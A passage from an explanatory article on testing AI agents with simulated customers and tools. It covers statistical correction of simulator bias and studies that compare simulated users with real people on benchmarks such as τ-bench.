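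$$\text{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated leads and $\sigma_{y-f}^2$ is the variance of the real leads minus the simulated ones. Extra simulated scenarios reduce only the first term, so the number of real trials still limits the precision.

A biased simulator can be very useful here if its bias is steady across scenarios. If it overstated A's lead by exactly 3 points in every scenario, the second term of the variance would be zero. The simulator's usefulness depends on whether scenarios with a large simulated lead also have a large real one. The table assumes 50 matched scenarios and 1,000 simulated ones, with the shop's variance of 180 for both the real and the simulated leads. The 50 real results alone would give a standard error of 1.90 points.

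| Correlation between real and simulated leads | Standard error after correction | With the best weight on the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| 0.2 | 2.44 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 1.90 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 7.7 for the real trials alone. At a correlation of 0.5 or below, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the simulator. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every simulated result by a weight λ chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and 0 leaves only the real trials. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. Choosing λ from only 50 scenarios would slightly reduce the gain in the table's last column.

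Robot researchers already use this approach because real trials are slow. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms that pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a simulated copy of each real test. In one experiment, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 matched objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the interval's average width fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Based on their estimate of the trials saved, getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort.

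In another experiment, the correlation was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator did not help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of correction for robots that do finer manipulation.

Even if the simulator is accurate, rerun noise lowers this correlation, just as it lowers the correlation between two agents' scores. Badithela and colleagues therefore averaged 20 simulated trials for each real starting position, each starting from a slightly different position. The shop developer could likewise run each matched scenario many times in the simulator, where trials are easy to repeat. This wouldn't remove the luck in the real trials, so a correlation of 0.8 is probably too high to expect for an agent whose results vary a lot.

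The matched scenarios also have to be a random sample of the scenarios she wants to draw conclusions about. If she tries only easy requests with real customers, for safety, she will learn the simulator's bias only on easy requests. A real customer normally deals with just one agent, so she may have to pay testers to bring the same request to both. If she doesn't, she can correct each agent's average separately, using that agent's own matched trials.

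Finally, the basic method requires a simulator that was fixed without using the real trials that supply the correction. If the developer adjusts the simulated customers until they reproduce her 50 real results, the gap between simulated and real results will be smaller on those 50 scenarios than on new ones. She would then need fresh real trials to measure the bias.

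## How simulated results compare with results from people and real settings

Correcting a simulator's bias requires results from real use, which few developers have when they choose between agents. Some research teams have measured how far simulated results differ from real ones by replacing the simulator with people or real software. In the shop example, such an experiment might test the level of a score (would A average 62?), the difference between two agents (would A lead by seven points?) or only their ranking (would A lead at all?). Most of the evidence is about score levels.

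### People in place of the simulated customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people in the United States with 31 LLMs in the role of the customer in τ-bench. The people and the LLMs had the same 165 airline and retail tasks, agent (GPT-5.2) and scoring rule. Three groups of people each covered every task once, for a total of 495 conversations.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% with an LLM simulating the user. This 14-point gap is about five standard errors, so it isn't due only to luck in picking the highest of 31 results. The agent's success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose LLMs than with people. It was lower with four LLMs trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour, but the researchers attributed this to the LLMs' trouble following the role-play instructions, not to realism.

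People were harder to serve than GPT-4o playing the customer. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and used a polite phrase in 15%, compared with 49%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave its name and postcode in a full sentence and finished in three turns. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", didn't know which order it was, and took eight turns.

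The researchers conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode", partly because these customers give so much information at the start. Their experiment can't show which of the simulated customers' habits helped the agent, because the habits occur together. Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that early information helps little, since it barely changed how often their agent passed.

The paper combines its measurements in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four compare behaviour (style, information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors), and the other two compare ratings of the agent and the agent's success rates. For each habit in the behaviour scores, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, so GPT-4o's politeness gets 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or 48%. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the index, while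 groups of people compared with each other reached 92.7. Some of that gap may not matter for testing agents, because the style score includes habits such as how often a customer types a dash, which probably has little effect on whether a refund goes through.

The comparison of success rates matters more to a developer. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated a calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, weighted by the number of tasks. Among the 16 LLMs in the paper's main table, GPT-4o had the smallest error, 0.096, or 9.6 percentage points. Groups of people differed by 0.081. The full results include three general-purpose LLMs with smaller errors than GPT-4o: Qwen3-Next-80B at 0.087, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.086 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.081.

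The agent's success rates with the best simulators differed from its rates with one group of people by about as much as its rates with a second group of people would have. This supports using such a simulator to estimate roughly how often this agent succeeds on easy and hard tasks.

This standard is loose, though, because each group of people supplied only about 33 conversations per level, if the levels were equally large. Chance alone could separate two groups of that size by up to about 9 points. A larger experiment would set a stricter standard, which the simulators might not meet. An error of 8 to 10 points is also larger than many of the differences between agents that developers want to measure.

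It is also hard to know in advance which simulator to trust. GPT-3.5-turbo's error was 34 points. A simulator's resemblance to people is a poor guide, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet closely matched people's success rates even though its overall index was 60.3, one of the lowest.

The human results also have weaknesses. The participants followed a script and had no refund of their own at stake. An LLM screened their conversations, and the researchers kept only those in which it judged that the person had played the role properly. A 2025 audit by Zhu and colleagues also found problems with τ-bench's tasks and scoring. Because people and LLMs faced the same tasks, these problems probably distort the success rates more than the gap between them. They could still affect the gap if, for example, a scoring rule allows only one route to a solution and people depart from it more often than LLMs do.

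The scoring rule also agreed poorly with the customers. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The researchers think the rule fails to capture what users care about. But customers can't see the shop's database, so some may not have noticed that the agent changed the wrong order.

### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

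Seshadri and colleagues recruited a more varied set of people, in nine groups. Eight groups had about 40 participants each, and one had 22. Six groups came from the United States, with speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English each divided into three age bands. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

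The researchers chose the tasks by running the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate over these 18 tasks was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with US participants.

That five-point difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points across the six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, but in only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

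The way the researchers chose the tasks explains part of this. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The agent therefore probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in new simulated runs too. Chance failures like these don't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but that level has only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of the drop.

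The differences between speakers are based on more data. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues tested this gap with generalized estimating equations, a form of regression that accounts for correlation between each person's four conversations. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively (p = 0.001), though this comparison includes the group of only 22.

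The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tests only with the standard simulated customer would not see this gap, and could choose the wrong agent if one candidate handles dialects much better than the other.

Success rates for the youngest age band ranged from 41.0% to 49.2% across countries, with no significant differences (all p > 0.49). This is weak evidence that the countries are alike, because with about 160 conversations per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more.

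The difference of up to 9 points in success rate between simulated customers is also less certain than the dialect gap. Welch's test on the lowest and highest success rates, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, gives a p-value of about 0.03. But this is the widest gap among six possible pairs, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.20. The effect is still likely to be real, because Jain and Sandhu found a fifteen-point range on a larger set of tasks.

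### Telling the simulator to behave more like a person

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested on 50 tasks whether new instructions would make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user. The prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points.

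When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to limit polite phrases, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. They also gave the customer a typical name and a home city, which lowered the error for India by 7.9 points, raised it for Kenya by 8.6 and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

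Rerun noise could account for some of these shifts. With the less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that the levels are sensitive to the prompt. But if an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, two sets of five runs with the same prompt will have different numbers of successes 75% of the time.

### Simulated tools and a live shopping assistant

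Simulators often imitate software as well as people. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of tools that agents use in personal apps, such as workplace chat and email. They sent valid and deliberately faulty requests to the real tools, recorded the responses, and had an LLM write programs that behave the same way.

They checked 14 simulated tools from Lark, a workplace platform with chat and calendars, against 50 recorded requests, half of which had failed on the real service. The simulated tools matched the real outcome, success or failure, in 47 cases (94%). A version that an LLM wrote from the documentation alone matched in 29. That version often rejected valid requests and returned generic error messages where the real service gives specific ones.

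The Wilson interval for 47 out of 50 is 84% to 98%. Even 94% may be too low for long tasks. If errors were independent and as common in ordinary use as in this check, only 54% of tasks with ten tool calls would have no errors. The check was also easier than a full task, because the researchers restored the exact state of the real system before each request. In a full task, one wrong response can leave the simulated calendar in a state that the real one would never reach.

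Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's existing shopping assistant. They then gave an LLM each person's background and had it repeat the tasks as that person's "digital twin".

The twins had a high F1 score, 0.9, for predicting whether people would buy something. F1 combines the share of predicted purchases that were correct with the share of actual purchases that the twins predicted. The score is hard to interpret without knowing how many people bought something, because if 82% did, a twin that always bought would also score 0.9.

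Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterpart, and their sequences of actions overlapped little. How bad this is depends on how often a person would choose the same product twice. The twins might still be useful to a developer who only wants to know whether shoppers finish a purchase, but they would be much less useful for predicting which products an assistant will sell.

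### LLMs as participants in experiments

A typical social science experiment measures the difference between two groups of people under different conditions. Social scientists have tested whether LLMs in the participants' place show the same difference, which is closer to a comparison of two agents.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) compares the answers of 11 LLMs with people's answers in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The LLMs received the original instructions, and the sample sizes matched the originals. An LLM counted as reproducing an experiment if its answers showed the same effects as people's, with p-values below 0.01. The two best models, both from the Qwen family, reproduced seven of the nine experiments, and the smallest model reproduced one. Of the 99 combinations of model and experiment, 54 succeeded.

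A reproduced effect could still have the wrong size. In one experiment, participants forecast demand, and the researchers measured how much of each error they carried into the next forecast. In a stable market, the ideal share is 0. People's share was 0.59 and GPT-4's was 0.16. In an unstable market, the ideal is 0.94, and the shares were 0.89 for people and 0.33 for GPT-4. Both reacted too much in the stable market and too little in the unstable one, so GPT-4 counted as reproducing the effect. But in the unstable market, GPT-4 missed the ideal by 0.61, while people missed it by only 0.05.

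The spread of the LLMs' answers was often wrong too. When deciding how many units of a profitable product to order, people gave a wide range of answers, while the answers of four strong LLMs clustered on a few values. Low variation makes a significant result easier to get, so it may have helped some LLMs reproduce an effect.

Experiments with several interacting participants were harder to reproduce. In one, four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next. Some consumers know the product's quality, so a long wait suggests that it is good and a short wait suggests that it is bad. No LLM reproduced both effects. With the smallest model, even consumers who knew the quality and only had to compare two payoffs chose correctly 39% of the time, so the other consumers could learn very little from the length of the wait. A simulated market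 of LLM traders could go wrong in the same way, with one badly simulated role misleading all the others.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics. The researchers tested ten LLMs with four kinds of prompt, ranging from no role to a detailed life story. One of their scores estimates the probability that the LLM's data and the human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. A perfect imitation would score close to 1, but the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.53. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

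Their other score measures agreement on the size of effects. The best LLM reached 0.265, whereas a repeat of the experiments with people would be expected to reach about 0.93. The main problem was that LLMs poorly reproduced the relative sizes of the effects. Some produced effects of about the right size overall, but the correlation between human and LLM effect sizes never exceeded 0.31. A researcher who used LLMs to find the strongest of several interventions would therefore often pick the wrong one, and picking the best of several agents from simulated scores carries a similar risk.

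The two papers differ in their experiments, models and scoring, so neither refutes the other. Both show that a significant difference among simulated participants does not reliably indicate the size of the difference among people.

### Few studies compare several agents

The table shows what each study can test.

| Study | Comparison | Agents tested | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | Simulated customers and people | 1 | Level of a score |
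| Seshadri and colleagues | Simulated customers and people | 1 | Level of a score |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated shoppers and people | 1 | Level of purchases and ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated and real tools | None | Single tool responses |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLM participants and people | None | Differences between experimental conditions |
| Liu and colleagues | LLM participants and people | None | Differences between experimental conditions |
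| Zhou and colleagues | Rankings by simulated and real users | 9 | Ranking of agents |

An experiment with one agent can't show how simulation affects a comparison between agents, because the bias in the difference depends on the simulator's error for each agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* also tests a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated users. The ranking of the five simulators stays much the same with that agent, but this doesn't show whether simulation preserves the ranking of agents.

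Only Zhou and colleagues compared how simulators and real users ranked agents. The most accurate of their six simulators ordered about 30 of 36 pairs as real users did. A random ranking would do that well less than 1% of the time, and the best of six random rankings less than 4% of the time, so the simulator was almost certainly better than chance. But the study covered only nine agents and one kind of work, building things such as web apps and designs. The six or so pairs the simulator misordered may well be closely matched agents, which are the ones developers most need help ranking.

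Zhou and colleagues also checked whether existing measures of realism could detect a bad simulator. They planted ten faults, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or ending the conversation early. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six. A fourth, from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, detected none. Their own set detected all ten, but they designed it with these kinds of failure in mind.

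A simulator can rank agents well only if it can tell good conversations from bad ones. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested this on 909 conversations in which people worked with LLM assistants on mathematics or documents and then rated the conversations. Ratings from simulators trained for this purpose tracked people's ratings more closely than ratings from simulators that were only prompted. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers ratings of conversations, and small errors in those ratings could still reverse the ranking of two similar agents.

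One reason for the shortage is the cost of collecting conversations with people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) already called direct comparisons of simulated and human behaviour "scarce", and comparing agents takes far more data. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a simulator bias that shifts the difference between two agents' success rates by 5 percentage points. If the agents succeed with people about 64% of the time and she can run as many simulated trials as she wants, she needs roughly 1,450 conversations with people for each agent. With 495 per agent, she could reliably detect only a bias of about 9 points or more. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

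### What simulators do well

The main argument for simulators is the time and money that studies with people require. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, a participant needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. In *MCP-Persona*, each GPT-5 task attempt cost an average of 9 cents. Sun and colleagues point out that companies may change an assistant weekly or even daily, while a study with users takes weeks to plan and run. Some tests would also be hard to run without simulation because they would need access to people's private messages and accounts.

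Simulators also let developers repeat a scenario. After changing how an agent handles refunds, a developer can test it with the same simulated customer and request as often as she likes, which she couldn't do with a real customer who has already received the refund.

For comparisons of many agents, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators first and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The smaller set can show whether an agent's large lead in simulation holds with people, but by the calculation above, it will rarely show which of two closely matched agents is better.

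Simulators are most useful for finding faults, because a fault can be worth fixing even if it occurs more or less often in simulation than in real use. Wang and colleagues found that weaker agents sometimes skipped a step and entered a colleague's phone number where the calendar tool required an account ID. A few simulated trials are enough to reveal that mistake, and the developer can rerun them to check the fix.

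The failures found in simulation aren't representative of failures with real customers, however. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of those with people (p ≈ 0.03, Fisher's exact test). Failures with people usually came from the customer, through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. A shop agent that has dealt only with simulated customers may have had little chance to fail in those ways.
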